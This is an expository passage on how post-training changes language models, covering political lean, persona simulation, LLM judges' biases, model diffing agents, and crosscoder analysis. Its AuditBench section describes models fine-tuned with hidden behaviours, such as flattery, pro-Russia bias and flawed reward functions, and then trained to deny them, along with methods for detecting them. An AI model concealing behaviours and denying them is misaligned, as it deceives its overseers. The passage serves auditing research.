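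Neutral answers also affected consistency. The consistency of Gemma's answers across five wordings of the question fell from 60.8% to 49.5% after tuning. With the "neutral" and "not sure" answers removed, it hardly changed (from 67.8% to 68.2%). This suggests that the drop came mainly from the extra neutral answers, not from more switching between opposite sides.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the models' partisan lean, and that pretraining data is not the main source. However, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about three to one on average across the training datasets it examined, and that the imbalance was already present in the pretraining data. A base model's training text can therefore have a partisan lean that doesn't appear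 in the model's average survey answer.

### Why a base model has no single opinion

A base model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another. To predict how a document continues, it has to infer what kind of person is writing and what that person would say next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a base model as able to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. They credit earlier writers with the idea and present it as useful but possibly incomplete.

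*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares how a language model takes on a speaker's role to a game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object at the start, but a model can answer without picking one, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. Many objects therefore remain possible. Similarly, many speakers remain possible as the model generates text, and each new piece of text rules some out.

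As a simplified formula, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is an average over speakers $s$:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,P(y\mid s,x)$$

Suppose 90% of progressive writers and 20% of conservative writers would agree with some statement. If the prompt makes the two kinds of writer equally likely, the model agrees 55% of the time. If different wording makes a conservative writer 80% likely, agreement falls to 34%, even though the model's weights are the same.

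Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found this kind of sensitivity in practice. They presented 89 political statements, each in its original form, reworded and reversed to express the opposite view, with ten different ways of asking for a response. Agreeing with both a statement and its opposite cancels out in their measure, so a model that agrees with everything gets no political score. With "Give your opinion on the provided statement", the Llama-2-7B base model came out moderately left-wing. With "Please respond to the provided statement", it came out strongly right-wing, while Llama-2-7B-Chat leaned left. The tuned models generally leaned further left than their base models and varied less with the wording. (The base models' scores are also less certain, because many of their answers were too poor to use.)

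Subtracting a base model's opinion score from its tuned version's therefore compares a mix of speakers with something closer to a single speaker. Part of the difference comes from the Assistant's views and part from the speakers the prompt suggested to the base model. Refusals and toxicity also depend on who the prompt suggests is speaking. Pythia's refusals rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt described a polite assistant, since such a character is likely to refuse. When a base model continues a hateful sentence with more hate, it may be correctly predicting what that writer would say.

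No single prompt reveals the base model's "real" opinion, so researchers can prompt it to answer as several different speakers, including an AI assistant, and report the range of results as well as the average. If the base model already answers like the tuned one when the prompt introduces an assistant, tuning may mostly have made that character the default. If no reasonable description of an assistant produces the tuned model's answers, tuning has probably changed the character too.

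### Predicting what people do

A model that imitates many kinds of people might also predict them better than one trained to be a good assistant. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this on 120 pairs of base and tuned models and 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds. In the bargaining game, for instance, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. The models read the game so far, and the researchers calculated the probability that the person would accept the latest offer:

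$$p_{\text{accept}}=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{\sum_d p(d)}$$

where $d$ runs over the allowed decisions. The model whose predictions correlated better with people's actual choices won the comparison.

| Task | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |

The base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. They also won about five to one when both models got plain text and when both got the chat template, so prompt format made little difference to the overall result. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly, didn't eliminate the base models' lead in bargaining and negotiation.

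The tuned models did better on simpler decisions. They beat the base models about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. They were also ahead in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. People's choices in these games correlated fairly well with the equilibrium, at 0.62.

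Shapira and colleagues infer that tuning shifts predictions from what people actually do towards what they should do. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and the tuned models predict this less well than the base models do. Overconfidence might explain part of the result, since probabilities bunched near 0 and 1 give little information about which offers are borderline. But it alone wouldn't explain why the tuned models did better on the simpler tasks. Textbook games are also common in training data, so the tuned models may be better at recalling the standard solution.

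The number of wins overstates the independent evidence. Filters removed over half of the 480 possible comparisons, mostly because models gave the allowed decisions too little probability or predicted people poorly. Of the remaining 235, 97 involved Qwen models. Still, the base models' advantage appeared across all 23 model families. Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people should probably test the base version too.

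Base models aren't more human-like in every respect. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) studied repetition priming, people's tendency to process a word more easily when they have recently seen it. They had seven base and eight tuned models classify nouns as living or non-living. Each noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances. They measured how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to that of the wrong one from the first appearance to the last.

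Repetition improved the base models' performance by 5.0 to 6.9, regardless of how many words came in between. The tuned models gained less, and in most of them the benefit faded with distance. In two, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, repetition made performance worse. Repetition also made forty people faster at a matching task, from 648 to 539 milliseconds on average. Their benefit also faded with distance, but repetition never hurt them or the base models. A second experiment, in which models and people filled in a missing word, showed much the same pattern.

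Ren and Wang describe the base models' processing as automatic and the tuned models' as controlled, two terms from cognitive psychology. Simple copying explains much of the base models' result, because the prompt also contained the earlier answers and a model could reuse the one beside the same noun. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the benefit from repeated words. Most tuned models then did worse on repeated words than on new ones, which copying alone doesn't explain.

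The tuned models also received their chat template and the base models did not, so the template may account for some of the gap. Ren and Wang showed that the contrast held in Llama 3 across three wordings of the task, but they didn't test the tuned models in plain text. Because their tuned models had already finished training, they also couldn't tell whether SFT or preference tuning caused the change.

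## Using other language models to judge and find differences

Several of the results so far depend on a language model to score or label the replies. Claude counted the disclaimers in Maczan's study, and GPT-4 scored Llama-2-70B with the URIAL prompt about as high as its chat version. Judge models are popular because they can assess thousands of replies cheaply. When the replies come from a base model and its tuned version, the main risk is that the judge gives higher scores for the length and polish that tuning produces, regardless of content.

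### Setting up a judge

The judge usually reads a request and two replies, then picks the better reply or declares a tie. The replies are labeled "A" and "B" to hide which model is the tuned one. A base model's reply can still reveal its source if it runs on into another invented question, so a stop sequence is useful here too.

The judge should read every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A verdict counts only if it is the same both times; otherwise the pair is a tie. Scoring accuracy, completeness and clarity separately is better than asking only for an overall verdict, because tuning can improve one and harm another. People should also label a random sample of the pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts, so that the researcher can report how often their labels match the judge's.

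In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared several versions of this procedure, using five judge models and 400 pairs of replies that people had labelled. The version that combined swapped order, scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human labels by 7.5 points to 71.0%, the highest in the study, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.5 points to 69.5%.

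Some of that agreement is luck, because there are only three possible verdicts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini's kappa was 0.549, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about 36% of the pairs. A judge like this can show which of two models does better over hundreds of pairs, as long as its errors don't favour one side, but its verdict on any single pair is weak evidence.

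### The bias towards length and polish

To find out whether judges' errors do favour one side, Soumik also gave them pairs of replies with the same content but a different presentation, where the right verdict was a tie. In one set, one reply used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. In another, one reply was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The bias score is

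$$b=P(\text{prefers the feature})-P(\text{prefers its absence})$$

so 0 means no bias and 1 means that the judge always prefers the reply with the feature.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

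If a tie counts as half a win, a reply with the feature wins $(1+b)/2$ of the time. Suppose a tuned model gives the same information as its base model but puts it in markdown. The tuned model would win 86% of the comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and 55% with GPT-4o. Going by Gemini's result, post-training would seem to have greatly improved the answers.

Formatting can make a reply easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. But two people who judged a small sample of 30 markdown pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

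The length bias is less uniform. When the shorter reply really was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time, so the bias isn't simply a failure to recognise padding. It is uncertain how far these figures apply to base and tuned pairs, since their replies can differ far more in length, as they did for Llama-2 on Lake and colleagues' controversial questions.

Swapping the order of the replies, probably the best-known precaution, cancels a preference for the first or second reply, but that preference was at most 0.04 in these judges, and swapping does nothing about either bias. A more useful check is to strip the formatting from both replies, or have a third model rewrite both as plain prose of similar length, and then judge them again. The rewriting model must not correct mistakes, because that would help the base model. If the tuned model's lead disappears,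 it came from presentation. Both results are worth reporting, because tuning also changed the presentation.

These five judges are at least a year old, and newer ones may have different biases. But greater capability alone doesn't seem to remove bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. Researchers can easily test the judge they plan to use, because fifty same-content pairs are enough to reveal a bias as large as most of those in the table.

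### Finding differences nobody thought to test

Model diffing looks for differences between models that the researcher did not specify in advance, whereas a judge with fixed criteria measures only what the researcher thought to ask about. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model diffing method that needs only the two models' answers.

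The first step is to collect both models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences it finds between the two answers. A program then uses embeddings to group differences with similar meanings into clusters. A language model summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The program assigns the hypothesis to whichever model shows that trait in most of the listed differences.

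The last step is to test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Any two sets of answers differ in some ways by chance, and a language model can readily describe those differences as if they were habits. For each new pair of answers, a judge decides whether the described behaviour is stronger in the model that the hypothesis names ($J=1$), stronger in the other model ($J=-1$), or neither ($J=0$). Two measures follow for a hypothesis $h$ tested on $n$ prompts:

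$$f(h)=\frac{\#\{i: J_i\neq 0\}}{n}\qquad \text{acc}(h)=\frac{\#\{i: J_i=1\}}{\#\{i: J_i\neq 0\}}$$

Frequency, $f$, is how often the behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis then identifies the right model. Earlier work combined the two by subtracting the share of prompts with $J=-1$ from the share with $J=1$, which equals $f\times(2\,\text{acc}-1)$. A behaviour that distinguishes the answers on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, the same as one that distinguishes them on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The score therefore can't separate a real and specific finding from one that is barely better than chance.

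Kempf and colleagues used three more criteria: how interesting each hypothesis was, how abstract it was, and the acceptance rate. Three language models rated the first two from 1 to 5. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the original 1,000 prompts. A low rate means many of the method's hypotheses aren't supported by its own data.

The rival method in their comparison uses a sparse autoencoder, as BehaviorBox does, but applies it to the internal activity of a third model while that model processes both sets of answers. Features that are active much more often on one set become the hypotheses. The crosscoders in the next section instead use the internal activity of the two models being compared.

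### What the two methods found

Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on three pairs of models, none of which includes a base model. Two of the pairs consist of an instruction-tuned model and a version of it trained further to behave in a particular way. The papers in the rest of this section often call the starting model the "base", but here it is called the original model.

The first pair was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version trained on risky financial advice, which had made it give harmful advice more broadly. Both methods found this. The LLM method's hypothesis was that the trained model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts, so a researcher who kept only the most frequent differences would have discarded it. The LLM method also detected that the answers had become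 much shorter (an average of 68.1 tokens, down from 495.8), which the sparse-autoencoder method missed.

Both methods found undocumented changes in style between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A text search confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The LLM method described the first change as more use of tables, while the other method described it as more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in markdown. Their abstraction scores were 3.0 and 1.33, respectively.

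The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency across all three pairs. The LLM method's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, and the judge usually confirmed more of them. The LLM method is therefore more convenient for describing behavior, while the feature-based method is better at catching small formatting details.

Both methods missed the planted difference in the third pair, Gemma 2 9B Instruct and a version trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both reported shorter, less detailed answers and occasional repetition, and the LLM method also reported factual errors (72.0% accuracy, 26.5% frequency). These were real side effects of the training. The planted assumption didn't appear in the answers to the 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it any opportunity to, so no analysis of those answers could have found it. The scoring method doesn't count missed differences.

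Comparing a base model with its tuned version would probably turn up too many obvious differences. The first clusters of differences would be that the tuned model answers the question, stops when it has finished and uses headings. Giving both models worked examples in the same format should remove some of these. Adding more models to the comparison may also help. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a version of the LLM procedure that compares one model with several others and keeps only properties that none of the others has. Comparing the tuned model with other companies' tuned models in this way would filter out what all assistants have in common.

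### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts will miss any behaviour they don't trigger. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore built "diffing agents", language models that write their own prompts, compare the two models' answers and decide what to try next. An agent has at most ten turns and can request up to five samples per prompt from each model. The team tells it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to state what the difference is and when it occurs. The team ran the agent 50 times per pair of models, each time from a different starting prompt.

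The agents found some differences so specific that nobody would probably have written a benchmark for them in advance. When asked for a short story about someone brave in a given profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male protagonists and often named them "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both names and gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make a weapon, but Gemini 3 Pro mentioned them only if the user had brought up self-harm.

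An agent with so much freedom to search can also find differences that don't exist. Suppose two identical models both show some habit in half of their replies. In five samples from each, the chance that one model shows it at least four times and the other at most once is about 7%. An agent that looks at dozens of habits will see several such gaps.

The first control test is to give the agent the same model twice, so that any difference it reports is false. Google DeepMind found that the rate of false reports was generally low and expects that having a separate agent check each finding would lower it further.

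In the second control, the team introduced one known change by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as "reply in French" when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. Even an instruction that doesn't apply can slightly alter a model's answers, so a program inserted the instruction only when another model confirmed that the condition was met. Ideally, the agent would report only this change.

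Each report could earn half a point for the behaviour and half for the condition, with partial credit for a narrower version of either. The agent often solved the problem at least partly. In the French case, it reported that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters, which earned full marks. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. One condition was that the prompt contained spelling errors, but none of the 50 starting prompts had any. In one run with that condition, the agent missed a switch to British English and instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

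These tests also show why access to the original model is useful. Google DeepMind compared the agent with a nearly identical one that had access only to the changed model, as in ordinary auditing. The single-model agent often noticed blatant changes, such as avoiding the letter "e", so the team switched to subtle ones, such as answers that were 10% longer or Python code with different indentation. The agent with both models did better in almost every case. When the indentation changed, it reported the new spacing but not the condition under which the model used it. The single-model agent reported that the model called all its fictional cats and dogs "Barnaby". That may well be true, but the agent could not check whether the original model did the same.

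Diffing agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender, even though they could write any prompt. They reported that the trained model gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI when discussing safety-critical subjects. Spot checks confirmed several of these differences. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, which had changed in many ways besides the intended one. This makes the model a poor choice for a test with a single right answer, but ordinary post-training also changes many things at once, so the same failure is likely when comparing a base model with its chat version. The agent will focus on the largest differences and may not report a small but important one.

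### AuditBench and the value of the original model

Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches an existing assistant one particular thing, is an easier case than full post-training. It also matters in practice to companies that let customers fine-tune their models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent receives the customer's training data and both the original and fine-tuned models, then rates how harmful the fine-tuning is, a task that is harder without the training data.

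In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for practising that harder task. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained each model to deny having the behaviour, again in two ways, for a total of $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

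An investigating agent questions one of these models, the target, and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by dropping the chat template and having a helper model write many openings for the target to continue. The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations.

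None of those tools uses the original model. An auditor who has it can exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning changed. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* does this with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, setting $\alpha=1$ raises it by roughly another factor of ten, to about 1%. A behaviour that otherwise appears once in a thousand samples then becomes much easier to observe. *Diff Mining* also compares logits and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more or less likely. The list gives clues about the fine-tuning even when the text used for the comparison is on an unrelated subject.

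*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applies a related idea to the AuditBench models' weights. It subtracts each original weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and splits the difference into components of decreasing size, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

It keeps only the largest component, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, and adds it back to the original weights. The hope is that this component holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training to deny it. The resulting model answers 15 questions designed to get it to admit the behaviour, and GPT-5 makes ten guesses about the behaviour from the answers.

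This succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% on those trained on conversations. The gap is probably because the method mostly restores a model's earlier tendency to confess. Before they were trained to deny their behaviour, the document-trained models admitted it 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models only 10.5%, so there was less to restore. The comparison with AuditBench's own results isn't exact, because Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. Still, the figures for document-trained models are high enough that the original model probably helped.

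The method did worst on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, such as adding flaws when writing reward functions for other AI systems. It also did badly on a different model with 52 planted habits, all supposed preferences of a reward model. Keeping one component revealed none of the habits, and keeping three revealed three.

Some of this benefit may be possible without the original model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests the same weight method alongside one that amplifies differences in logits. The logit method performed equally well, and it could also use a model with a safety prompt as the reference when the original was unavailable.

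The original model can also serve as a control when an auditor suspects a particular behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on that behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in a model that already has it. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, but the separation disappeared when too many parameters were trainable, presumably because any model can learn the behaviour with enough training.

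### Training a model to describe its own changes

Having a fine-tuned model describe its own changes would be simpler, but models do this poorly by default. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train models to do it with a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning.

They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a different favourite topic that it brought up only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of the copies. Its training objective was to make each copy name its own topic:

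$$L(A)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q)$$

Here $M_i\oplus A$ is copy $i$ with the adapter $A$ attached, $q$ is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and $y_i$ is the right answer. They used 4,660 copies for training and kept 100 for the test.

A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the score averaged 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 without it, and 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well when an invisible character replaced the secret code as the trigger. In a separate experiment, another adapter scored 4.22 at recovering the common headline behind a set of news stories that a model had learned.

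But the adapters found only the kind of change they were trained to report. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news headlines, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as having no adapter. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead, it got none of the 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that producing a hidden behaviour is easier for a model than working out what triggers it.

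In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and eight much more varied groups of planted behaviours. They also added a round of DPO that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool they tested. The adapter's lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool. The adapter produced at least some correct reports on 50 of the 56 models.

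The adapter also produced many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, it often reported behaviours from its own training examples that the model didn't have. It therefore does badly on the equivalent of the identical-models test, where nothing has changed and the right answer is to report nothing. Even a true report doesn't prove that something changed. In another experiment, the adapter reported the planted behaviour 8% to 10% of the time even though the model it started from already had that behaviour. An auditor has to check each report against both models' behaviour before concluding that fine-tuning introduced the behaviour.

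The test of these adapters that comes closest to a realistic case used a copy of the model with 52 planted habits. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 questions described 16 of the habits, compared with only two without it. But the answers with the adapter never mentioned the habits' shared aim of scoring well with a reward model.

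## Comparing weights and internal activations

Comparing the two models' weights and internal activations can show where in the network they differ, and whether a behaviour that looks new relies on parts the base model already had.

### Subtracting the weights

Post-training changes a model only by changing its weights, so the differences between the tuned and base weights capture every change it made. For each weight matrix, the difference is $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Some auditing methods split these differences into components.

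The usual measure of the size of $\Delta W$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, often divided by the same quantity for $W_{\text{base}}$. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuned models stayed close to their base models. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic dimension", meaning that it can succeed by adjusting fairly few independent quantities.

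Rank is the number of independent directions in $\Delta W$. A difference of rank 1 has the form $\sigma uv^\top$. It responds to a single pattern $v$ in the layer's input and adds a multiple of a single vector $u$ to the output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an arbitrary difference takes 16.8 million numbers to describe, but one of rank 16 takes about 131,000. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly always gives $\Delta W$ full rank, because small incidental changes occur in every direction. Measuring how much of the size of $\Delta W$ comes from its few largest components is therefore more useful than measuring its rank.

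Sparsity, the share of weights that did not change at all, depends on the number format as well as the training. Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change of 0.1% in a weight disappears in rounding. Released models can therefore look more alike than they were during training.

A small weight difference can still have a large effect on some inputs. Suppose a rank-1 difference and random noise have the same size in our 4,096-wide matrix. On an input that matches the pattern $v$, the rank-1 difference changes the output 64 times as much as the noise ($\sqrt{4096}=64$). Such changes can also build up over dozens of layers, and one changed token can change the rest of a reply.

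Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fine-tuned two versions of the OLMo 2 7B base model, limiting the weight changes to rank 16. Both were trained on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations and the same 1,994 questions about whether a human or an AI wrote a German news text, but one had the correct answers and the other had random ones. On 400 new texts, sensitivity ($d'$, which is 0 at chance) was 4.28 for the version trained on correct answers and 0.13 for the other. Both versions had the same rank limit, so knowing the rank of the weight difference would not have helped predict which one could do the task.

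Swapping weights between the models is more informative than measuring how the weights differ. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes replacing the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with those of its chat version, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who trained it, the hybrid first answered that it was ChatGPT, by OpenAI, and named Google only after 20 to 25 of the 26 layers had been replaced. The researchers guess that the early hybrids represented being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most common in the base model's training text. No summary of $\Delta W$ would have suggested this result, though it is informal and comes from one model.

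### Activations and feature dictionaries

Activations are the numbers a model computes for a particular text using its weights, which are the same for every text. Comparing the activations of the two versions shows how the changed weights affect what the model computes for that text. In Gemma 2 2B, each layer outputs 2,304 numbers for every token, and researchers can give both versions the same text and compare these numbers.

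A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A concept more often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across all the numbers. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind BehaviorBox, can learn a dictionary of such directions, called features or latents, and rebuild the activations $h(x)$ for text $x$ from them:

$$h(x)\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Only a few features, often about 100 out of tens of thousands, are active at any token.

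Training a separate dictionary for each model would leave the problem of matching up their features. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both. Each feature is equally active in the two models but has its own direction in each:

$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

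If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The lengths of the two directions therefore give a simple measure of how specific the feature is:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has zero length. Features that score above 0.9 count as "chat-only", but they may not all be concepts that chat tuning added.

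### Why early crosscoders found false chat-only features

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of the original design on layer 13 of the two Gemma 2 2B models. It reported 3,176 chat-only features, but a relatively small share of them had a clear meaning. The researchers traced the problem to the penalty that keeps most features inactive. This design, the L1 crosscoder, minimises the errors in rebuilding both models' activations plus

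$$\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every direction costs something in proportion to its length, so training can eliminate one that is weak but real. Suppose that a feature's activity is always 1, and that the true strength of a concept is 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. For a true strength $a$, the best length $d$ minimises $(a-d)^2+\lambda d$. The solution is $a-\lambda/2$, or 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, the length is 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature then looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept too. Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage.

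Their other error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared feature, for a penalty of $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. It can also use two features that are active on the same texts, one for each model, for a penalty of $f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$. These are equal, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder uses the pair, one feature looks chat-only and the other base-only, even though both models have the concept. The researchers found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction.

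To detect both errors, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The same calculation for the chat model gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. Calculating this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed shows which error occurred. The concept is still in the missed part of the base activations after complete shrinkage, but in the reconstructed part after latent decoupling, because other features supplied it.

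Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the rebuilt part. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, an average of $k$ per text position. This rule doesn't penalize longer directions, and two features for one concept use two places in a fixed budget instead of one. The new crosscoder produced fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. They also compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features with the same number of top-scoring BatchTopK features, and more of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold.

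The surviving features were also easier to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responded to questions about the model's own experiences ("When were you scared?"). Several concerned refusals but had different triggers. For example, a feature for stereotypes was strongly active when a user said they disliked French people, but inactive when a user asked how to build a bomb.

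### Transplanting features into the base model's activations

A feature can be specific to the chat model and have no influence on what it writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13 and added the chat directions of a chosen set of features $S$:

$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions on 512 conversations. If the features matter, adding them should reduce the divergence.

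For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the tested features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ reduced it by 50% near the start of the reply, and the other half reduced it by only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the high-scoring half did no better than the low-scoring half. But when the researchers ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the high-scoring half did almost as well as the BatchTopK features, which shows that the L1 crosscoder had found useful features that $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ did not identify.

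Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Using all their features reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of a reply and by 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. The features therefore explain how a chat model begins a reply better than how it continues.

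About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were active mainly on chat markers. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at the markers worked at least as well as adding the more specific half of the features. This may be partly because the base model had little or no training on the markers.

### A dictionary of the difference

Even with BatchTopK, crosscoders favour shared features, because one shared feature reduces the error for both models. A feature specific to one model has to be unusually important to be learned. Dumas and colleagues avoided this bias by training a sparse autoencoder directly on $h^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}$. In the same kind of transplant test, it recovered 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A smaller version with only 2,304 features still recovered 82%, so the advantage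 did not come from learning more features.

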